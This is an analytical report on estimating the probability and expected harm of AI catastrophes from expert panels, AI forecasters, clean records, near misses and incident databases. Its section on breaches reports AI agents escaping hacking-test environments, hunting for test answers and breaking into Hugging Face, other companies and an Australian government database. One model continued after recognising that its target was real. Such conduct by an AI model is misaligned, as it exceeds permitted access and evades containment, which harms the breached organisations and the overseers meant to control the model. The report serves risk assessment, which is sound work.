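In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The rapid scenario's 10% chance of losing more than 800 million people, a tenth of the world's roughly eight billion, means more than 80 million expected deaths. The slow scenario's 2% chance of the same loss means more than 16 million.

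Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Both rows of the table are conditional, so an overall estimate also needs the probability of each scenario. The survey asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, describes this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute later corrected the wording in its report. The predicted share can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it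 rapid anyway, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

The assessor therefore has to find the probability of each scenario elsewhere and state it openly. With a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, the risk by 2100 would be (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4%. This calculation still leaves out rates of progress between rapid and slow.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

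A larger group of experts gave much more alarming answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* words the question as how likely each level of harm is "to occur" from that risk between 2025 and 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and the environment.

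The experts first assumed that nobody would take any further precautions specific to AI. On that assumption, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They then assumed that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | No new precautions | 95% interval | With practical measures |
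|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with practical measures in place. The figure for environmental harm comes from only the 34 experts who claimed expertise in it.

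The order of the table is a poor guide to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. Averaging also treats each step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which means at most 99 deaths, scores 3. A risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm also scores 3, but catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, so this risk carries more than 500,000 expected deaths. The probability of each severity level is much more useful for estimating expected harm than the average score.

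### Checking the two panels against each other

The Wave 9 answers imply a chance of about 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5% that the smaller event happens by 2031, and the figure for superforecasters is 17.5%. These are approximations because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give the event a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of happening, and a 50%, 10% and 25% chance, respectively, of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. The medians multiply to 15%, but multiplying each expert's two answers gives 5%, 6% and 22.5%, with a median of 6%.

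Even so, the comparison looks odd. The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone. The Wave 9 definition covers every cause and includes any event that killed a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so such an event can't be more likely than the Wave 9 event.

The best explanation is that the Delphi question covers all the harm a risk causes over five years, not just harm from a single event, so losses from thousands of separate crimes could add up to a catastrophe. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In Wave 9, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Five years at $25 billion each come to $125 billion. If AI were responsible for most of that, cybercrime would reach the Delphi threshold without any exceptionally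 large attack. Saeri and colleagues started with a threshold of $10 billion but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

Including intangible harms widens the definition further. AI could help a government make its rule permanent without killing 50 people in one event or causing $100 billion in damage. Such harms could account for much of the 18% figure for concentration of power, but they explain less of the figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

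The assumptions about precautions also differ. Wave 9's forecasts include the effects of whatever governments do, while the Delphi panel's higher figures assume no new precautions. With practical measures, the panel's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks falls to 12%, below 15.5%.

The estimates also differ because of the methods used. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The Delphi format may also have raised the estimates, because someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each level 20, including the catastrophic one. The experts clearly did more than that, since their answers varied between risks. But Zihlmann found that people's reported beliefs depend on an uninformative default, which is a reason to worry that the format still influenced their answers.

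The Delphi panel may also have been more worried than other experts to begin with. Some people nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. They add that their results are "within an order of magnitude" of those from forecasting platforms, but this is a weak check, because estimates of 3% and 20% would pass it.

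The definitions and assumptions could therefore explain most of the gap, but finding out exactly how much would require asking both panels the same question. Until then, the Wave 9 figure is the better input for assessing a single large accident or attack. The Delphi figures are more useful for deciding which kinds of harm deserve their own threat model.

The 18 risks also should not be combined into one figure, because the result depends on how they are related. If each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% with all 18 independent, but 10% with the same disaster behind them all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks are related, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

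Both panels also answered before OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches by their AI agents. The Harvard Gazette reported in October 2026 that these agents had breached hundreds of company and government systems that year. An assessor using either panel's numbers should therefore consider how the experts would answer now.

### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The best evidence about how well such forecasters perform comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 2.1% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by then (also cited in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*,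 2026). The experts put the chance of extinction at around 3%.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. The largest surprises were about AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
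|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. The four AI results also count as fewer than four separate mistakes, because a person who underestimated language models in general would get all four wrong.

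However, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have continued to underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

If the danger grows with the speed of progress, as the Wave 9 experts believe, people who underestimate progress will also tend to underestimate risk. Based on the Wave 9 figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90% would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 25% would raise that estimate to 4%. This increase is meaningful but far too small to explain why some people put the risk below 1% and others above 20%.

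The institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters' records on short-term questions are therefore not a good enough reason to prefer their lower estimates of risk, and the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks don't show that their higher estimates are right.

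This evidence is limited, since 38 questions can't separate people of similar skill very well, but there is little other evidence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not tell whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using panels instead of picking a favourite expert. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change is useless for forecasting a catastrophe, because it would be right every year until the catastrophe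 happened. For questions about the speed of AI progress, though, an assessor should compare any panel's forecast with an extension of the current trend.

### Why sceptics and concerned experts stayed apart

The institute followed the tournament with the adversarial collaboration that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

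The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the two medians do not show how experts in general are divided. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all subject experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

The project is more informative about why the groups disagreed. They differed over what powerful AI would lead to, and hardly over whether it is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

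The estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's 40%. Much of the 160-fold gap is therefore a disagreement about timing and about which outcomes count. An assessment of expected harm that stops at 2100 leaves out most of the harm the sceptics expect. Timing also matters for policy, since people who expect the danger centuries from now can reasonably think there is time to deal with it later.

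The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. One of the strongest questions the participants found for testing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

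In such a dispute, an assessor does better to calculate the expected harm separately with each group's probabilities and see whether the decision changes, because averaging can't settle the disagreement.

### AI forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using AI systems instead. An AI forecaster is usually one or more language models with software for searching news and data, working through a question and producing a probability. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some developers have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on past events, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because they already know what happened. The developers give the system only the information available before the event, see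 what it predicts, and adjust its instructions.

AI forecasters improved faster than their evaluators expected. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. The Forecasting Research Institute had already concluded in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on its own questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. It adds that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident or apply probability incorrectly.

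The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is part of the project. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

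Harford sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can observe them. If the AI forecasters estimate a 10% chance each year of an AI accident with 1,000 deaths, and none happens for 30 years, their estimates were probably too high. If 10% were correct, there would be only a 4% chance of going 30 years without such an accident. Small disasters provide evidence about large ones only if similar mechanisms cause both. A record of industrial accidents, for example, would provide little evidence about whether an AI system might deliberately seize power.

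Asking about disasters of several sizes also allows a check on consistency, since a larger disaster can't be more likely than a smaller one over the same period. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a prediction market that gave a 44% chance of an AI disaster causing $1 trillion in damage before 2070. Another market gave a lower chance of one causing $100 billion in damage or a million deaths, but it covered a much shorter period, so the two prices could still be consistent.

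The AI forecasters' estimates for a global catastrophe are close to those of the Wave 9 experts, but this agreement supports the estimates less than it seems to. Language models are trained on human writing and can search for published surveys, so an AI forecaster may partly be repeating human estimates. It may also share human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress.

AI forecasters have so far succeeded on ordinary questions about what will happen within months, but threat models depend on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that oversight fails if alignment has failed. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Newer systems have probably improved, but nobody has yet measured by how much. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using Freeciv, a strategy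 game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

For now, an assessor can reasonably use AI forecasters for the parts of a threat model that resemble questions they have forecast well, such as next year's losses from ransomware. They are also inexpensive enough to run hundreds of times with different wording, which would reveal answers that depend on the phrasing. Their estimates for steps deep in a conditional chain need as much scrutiny as human guesses.

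### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In autumn 2026, estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI kills everyone, became a subject of public debate. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded by reissuing their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They wrote in a new preface that current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

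Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction probabilities to justify public policy. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the panel that produced the Wave 9 results. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. This needs a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question, and human extinction by AI has none. The second is deduction from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk this way, with help from past observations, because the system is purely physical. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the third, subjective judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

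They also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Banning the open release of AI models, for instance, would place a heavy burden on some companies and users, who are entitled to an explanation. A panel's estimate of 5% is not an adequate explanation unless the panel can show how it arrived at that number.

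One reply is that a rough reference class is better than none. In *Forecasting AI Overview*, Steinhardt describes building one from historical catastrophes and extinctions and using it as a starting point for estimating AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the most uncertain parts of the estimate.

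A comparison with pandemics suggests that both sides are partly right. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a million people in a year within the next decade. They counted four comparable pandemics in the past 100 years, which gives a base rate of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The six forecasters' answers ranged from 10% to 30%, so judgement changed the answer by a factor of up to three even with a good reference class. But the past cases kept everyone within that range. Nothing similar limits estimates of extinction by AI, and those from serious participants have differed by a factor of more than 100.

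The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and has written that their spread suggests they are "not saying much about the world". The spread does show that many of the estimates must be badly wrong. But this doesn't mean that the risk is small or that governments can ignore it, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement about the risk. The argument about legitimacy applies here too, since people who might die in a catastrophe can ask why the state should expose them to it because of a controversial belief that the danger is negligible. Véliz also points out that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions.

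Some defenders reply that the stakes are so high that a precise probability doesn't matter. The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes this view in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He is very unsure how likely extinction is, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

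This calculation needs an estimate of how much the work will reduce the probability of extinction, rather than the probability itself, but that estimate is just as hard to justify. If the reduction were a hundred-millionth instead of a thousandth, the expected number of lives saved would be about 80. The argument is persuasive for cheap measures, such as asking a few mathematicians to study the problem, because even a tiny effect would be worth the cost. It is much weaker for measures with large and certain costs.

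The best defence of these numbers is therefore that they have a limited use. An assessor can find the probability at which a decision would change and check whether the credible estimates fall on both sides of it. Suppose a precaution would do as much harm as 100,000 deaths and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, it would be worthwhile if the risk is above 0.0125%. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both above that threshold, so a government would not need to know who is right, provided it trusted that the precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. If the precaution did 100 times as much harm, the threshold would be 1.25%. The two groups would then disagree about whether to adopt it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would apply in full.

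## Using past incidents and clean records as evidence

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on judgement because none has happened. But AI does have a record, which includes crimes, accidents, close calls and years without disaster. Assessors can use that record when they estimate expected harm, because both past harm and its absence are evidence about how much harm to expect.

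### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, r, every year, and ten years pass without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 5% when r is 26% and lower when r is higher. Ten clean years therefore rule out annual rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. They don't rule out a rate of 10%, which would make a catastrophe more likely than not within seven years.

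For longer records, dividing three by the number of clean years gives nearly the same limit. A hundred clean years rule out rates above about 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

These are upper limits. To get an expected rate, the assessor must also say how likely each rate seemed beforehand. Suppose an annual rate of 5% and one of 0.1% seemed equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 2.55%. Ten clean years have a 59.9% chance of occurring under the first rate and a 99.0% chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the probability that the true rate is 5% becomes:

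(0.5 × 0.95¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.377

The new expected rate is (0.377 × 5%) + (0.623 × 0.1%), or about 1.95%. Other records would change it by different amounts:

| Record | Probability that the rate is 5% | Expected annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 2.55% |
| Two clean years | 47% | 2.43% |
| Ten clean years | 38% | 1.95% |
| 100 clean years | 0.7% | 0.13% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 98% | 4.90% |

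Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the expected rate by about a quarter, while one catastrophe in the first year would nearly double it. The catastrophe is stronger evidence because it is 50 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

A clean decade also does little to settle a disagreement. Someone who was 90% sure of the higher rate beforehand would still be 84% sure afterward, and someone who was 10% sure would drop to 6%.

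### When the record is misleading

Both calculations assume that the rate stays the same, but AI systems keep becoming more capable. If only the last two of the ten years involved systems like today's, the assessor should use the row for two clean years, which barely changes the expected rate. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there had been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI, but that there were credible risks of a major AI-enabled attack within months or a year or two, if not already. These statements are consistent because a clean record from years when AI could give terrorists little help is poor evidence about the risk once it can help them more. If developers have since improved their safeguards, however, an old record of accidents will make current systems look more dangerous than they are.

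The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successful launches rule out only failure rates above about 28% per launch.

Survivorship can also bias a record. Suppose companies release ten similar AI systems, two cause serious accidents, and their makers withdraw those two. Anyone who studies only the eight systems still on sale will find no serious accidents. The assessor can avoid this bias by starting with a list of every system released.

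Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, so people who look back will always find that humanity has survived, whether the annual risk was 5% or 0.1%. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the rate, since no observer could have found anything else. Others imagine 1,000 civilisations facing each rate. After ten years, about 599 of the first group and 990 of the second would remain, so a survivor has a 62% chance of belonging to the safer group, the same result as an ordinary calculation that counts survival as evidence. This reply is persuasive if the survivor could equally well have belonged to either group, but the first group of philosophers disputes that. The problem doesn't affect disasters that leave plenty of people to record them, such as an accident that kills 1,000.

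### Near misses in nuclear power and aviation

Industries with few disasters can learn from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

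The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now studies such events in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, damaging the core. They call the event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid had held, but the Commission's analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

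Adding up these probabilities gives an expected number of accidents:

expected accidents = Σ P(accident | near miss i)

If a country has 20 near misses in a decade and each had a 0.5% chance of becoming a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns was 0.1, or about 1% a year. A decade without meltdowns would, by itself, show only that the annual rate was probably below 26%. The estimate from near misses is more precise, but it depends on the analysts' model of the plant. If a safeguard is weaker than they believe, every near miss will look less dangerous than it was.

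Near misses are useful only if people report them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report errors confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties. A rise in reports may therefore mean that pilots trust the system more, rather than that flying has become more dangerous.

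### The AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). They also reached user accounts on two other services.

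Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of company data.

Similar disclosures followed. In September, Google confirmed that its models had attacked three companies in May (Gibson, 2026, *Google agents attack outside companies*). Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. In June, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government database of health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's defence minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, *‘Extreme concern’ over first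 known AI hack of a government system*). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity and was still searching its records (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*).

An assessor who checked the public record on 1 July would have missed the breaches of April, May and June. When Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

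The calculation for clean records can allow for undetected events. If people detect only a fraction d of events, an apparently clean decade has probability (1 − rd)¹⁰. When d is one half, the upper limit on the annual rate doubles from 26% to 52%. A global catastrophe would be hard to miss, so the correction matters mostly for smaller events and near misses.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's search led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be applied to ordinary use of AI, because four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so they were not independent, and the models were in hacking tests without the usual safeguards.

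The breaches caused harm, but they were also near misses for something much worse. In a precursor analysis, an assessor would work out what else had to go wrong for the worse outcome to happen. For example, a threat model might have an agent escape its test environment (10%), nobody stop it in time (20%), and the agent then cause a major power cut (1%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.02%. If the assessor raises the first two to 90% and 50% because of the incidents, the product rises to 0.45%, more than 20 times as high, even with the last step unchanged.

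The evidence for raising the first two is good. According to Axios, weeks before the breach OpenAI staff had seen agents access the internet without permission, and on 27 June they responded to a security alert but decided that the test did not need to stop. There is less reason to change the last step. OpenAI attributed its models' actions to attempts to complete the tests, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. One of Anthropic's models stopped after recognising that its target was real, but another recognised this and continued. Assessors can use such details to update individual steps, but no model of AI accidents is as well tested as the models of nuclear plant accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that established methods of hazard analysis have so far had limited application to the most advanced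 AI.

### What incident databases count and miss

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI failures, and volunteer editors group reports of the same event. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents based on 4,406 reports, according to Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Counting reports instead of incidents would overstate the total about fivefold.

Malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of these incidents. Governance problems, effects on society and threats to human agency together account for fewer than 15%, although researchers emphasise them. They may be less common, but they are also less likely to appear in a database built from news stories. For example, a gradual loss of control over public decisions may have no specific victim or date, unlike a deepfake fraud.

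Under the definitions in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm, which includes a near miss. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* classes a near miss as an incident, so counts based on the two definitions can't be compared directly.

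The OECD also runs a monitor that classifies news stories automatically, but its labels are inconsistent. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the July breach an incident with realised harm. Ten days later, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) labelled a story about the same breach and a related one a hazard, with "no indication of realized harm". A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), used the incident label again. By contrast, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* groups 12 reports of the breach under one number.

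The OECD monitor's hazards also go well beyond near misses. For example, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (OECD, 2025) covers OpenAI's warning in December 2025 that its future models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. A count that included this warning would no longer measure how often events nearly caused harm.

Even with a perfect list of incidents, an assessor cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many times people used the systems. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use falls by a third, but total expected harm to society may still double. An assessor should therefore report both figures.

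### Checking a cyber-loss model against recorded losses

Cybercrime offers the best chance to compare a model with real losses, because attacks are common and some victims report what they lost. The invented ransomware example from earlier predicts 120 × 60 × 5% = 360 successful attacks a year at $220,000 each, or $79.2 million. Suppose the records for that year show 250 attacks at an average of $320,000, or $80 million. The totals nearly match only because the model predicted far too many attacks and far too small a loss from each. If the attacks were independent, chance alone would rarely take their number outside a range of about 320 to 400, so it probably doesn't explain the 250 recorded.

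The assessor should therefore compare the number of attacks and the average loss separately, then allow for unreported attacks. If only half of victims report an attack, 500 attacks succeeded. At the same average loss, the total was $160 million, twice the model's estimate.

The average cost of a breach can help test a model's estimate of the damage per breach, but not its estimate of how many breaches occur. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* gives figures from the company's 2026 report on data breaches. A quarter of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, and these cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches worldwide. If AI caused the whole difference, it would add about $250,000, or roughly 5%, to the cost of the average malicious breach. That would count against a model in which AI doubles the damage per breach, but not against one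 in which it doubles the number of breaches. AI may not have caused the difference, since criminals who use it may choose larger targets.

A single year's total is weak evidence about rare, enormous losses, because a model could predict ordinary years well and still be badly wrong about the worst ones.

### How outcomes distort judgement

People often treat a good result as proof of a good decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied this outcome bias in five experiments published in 1988. In one case, students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded than when the man died,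 although the physician had the same information in both versions.

The researchers found the same bias with monetary gambles. When asked, students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still depended on outcomes. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people in 2023 and found a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the original.

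The students had no reason to change their view of the operation, because they already knew that 8% of patients died. An AI assessor usually doesn't know the true rate, so an outcome gives some information about the decision. The mistake is to change one's mind by more than the evidence justifies. After ten clean years, the assessor in the earlier example should lower the expected rate by about a quarter, but concluding that the danger was imaginary would be outcome bias.

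The same bias can make a near miss look like a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people judged the manager of a space mission much more favourably after a lucky escape than after a failure, even though the manager's decisions were the same. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rocket seals whose failure later destroyed the shuttle. Finding it should have raised their estimate of the risk, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Similarly, even if the breach in Australia did little damage, the next one could do more.

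### Should regulators wait for demonstrated harm?

Casper and colleagues quote several politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal".

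One reason to wait for evidence of harm before restricting AI is that governments can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur. If speculation were enough, it could justify almost any restriction, and those restrictions would burden companies and users even if the danger never appeared. Better evidence also helps regulators choose a rule that works.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented ones have no record. Companies also decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a 2026 study of public comments to US regulators, describes a related danger called information capture, in which regulated parties gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex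 information.

Casper and colleagues also compare current demands for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that Bommasani's article did not list the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that the request is wrong. The historical comparison also relies on cases where the danger turned out to be real and leaves out feared harms that never occurred.

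The stronger argument against waiting is that, for rare catastrophes, it can mean running a large risk to learn rather little. Suppose a regulator thinks the annual rate of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, and decides to wait ten years for evidence. There is a 21% chance that the catastrophe happens during the wait. If it doesn't, the expected annual rate will still be 1.95%. For frequent, limited harms such as small frauds, waiting a year or two is much less dangerous and provides much more evidence.

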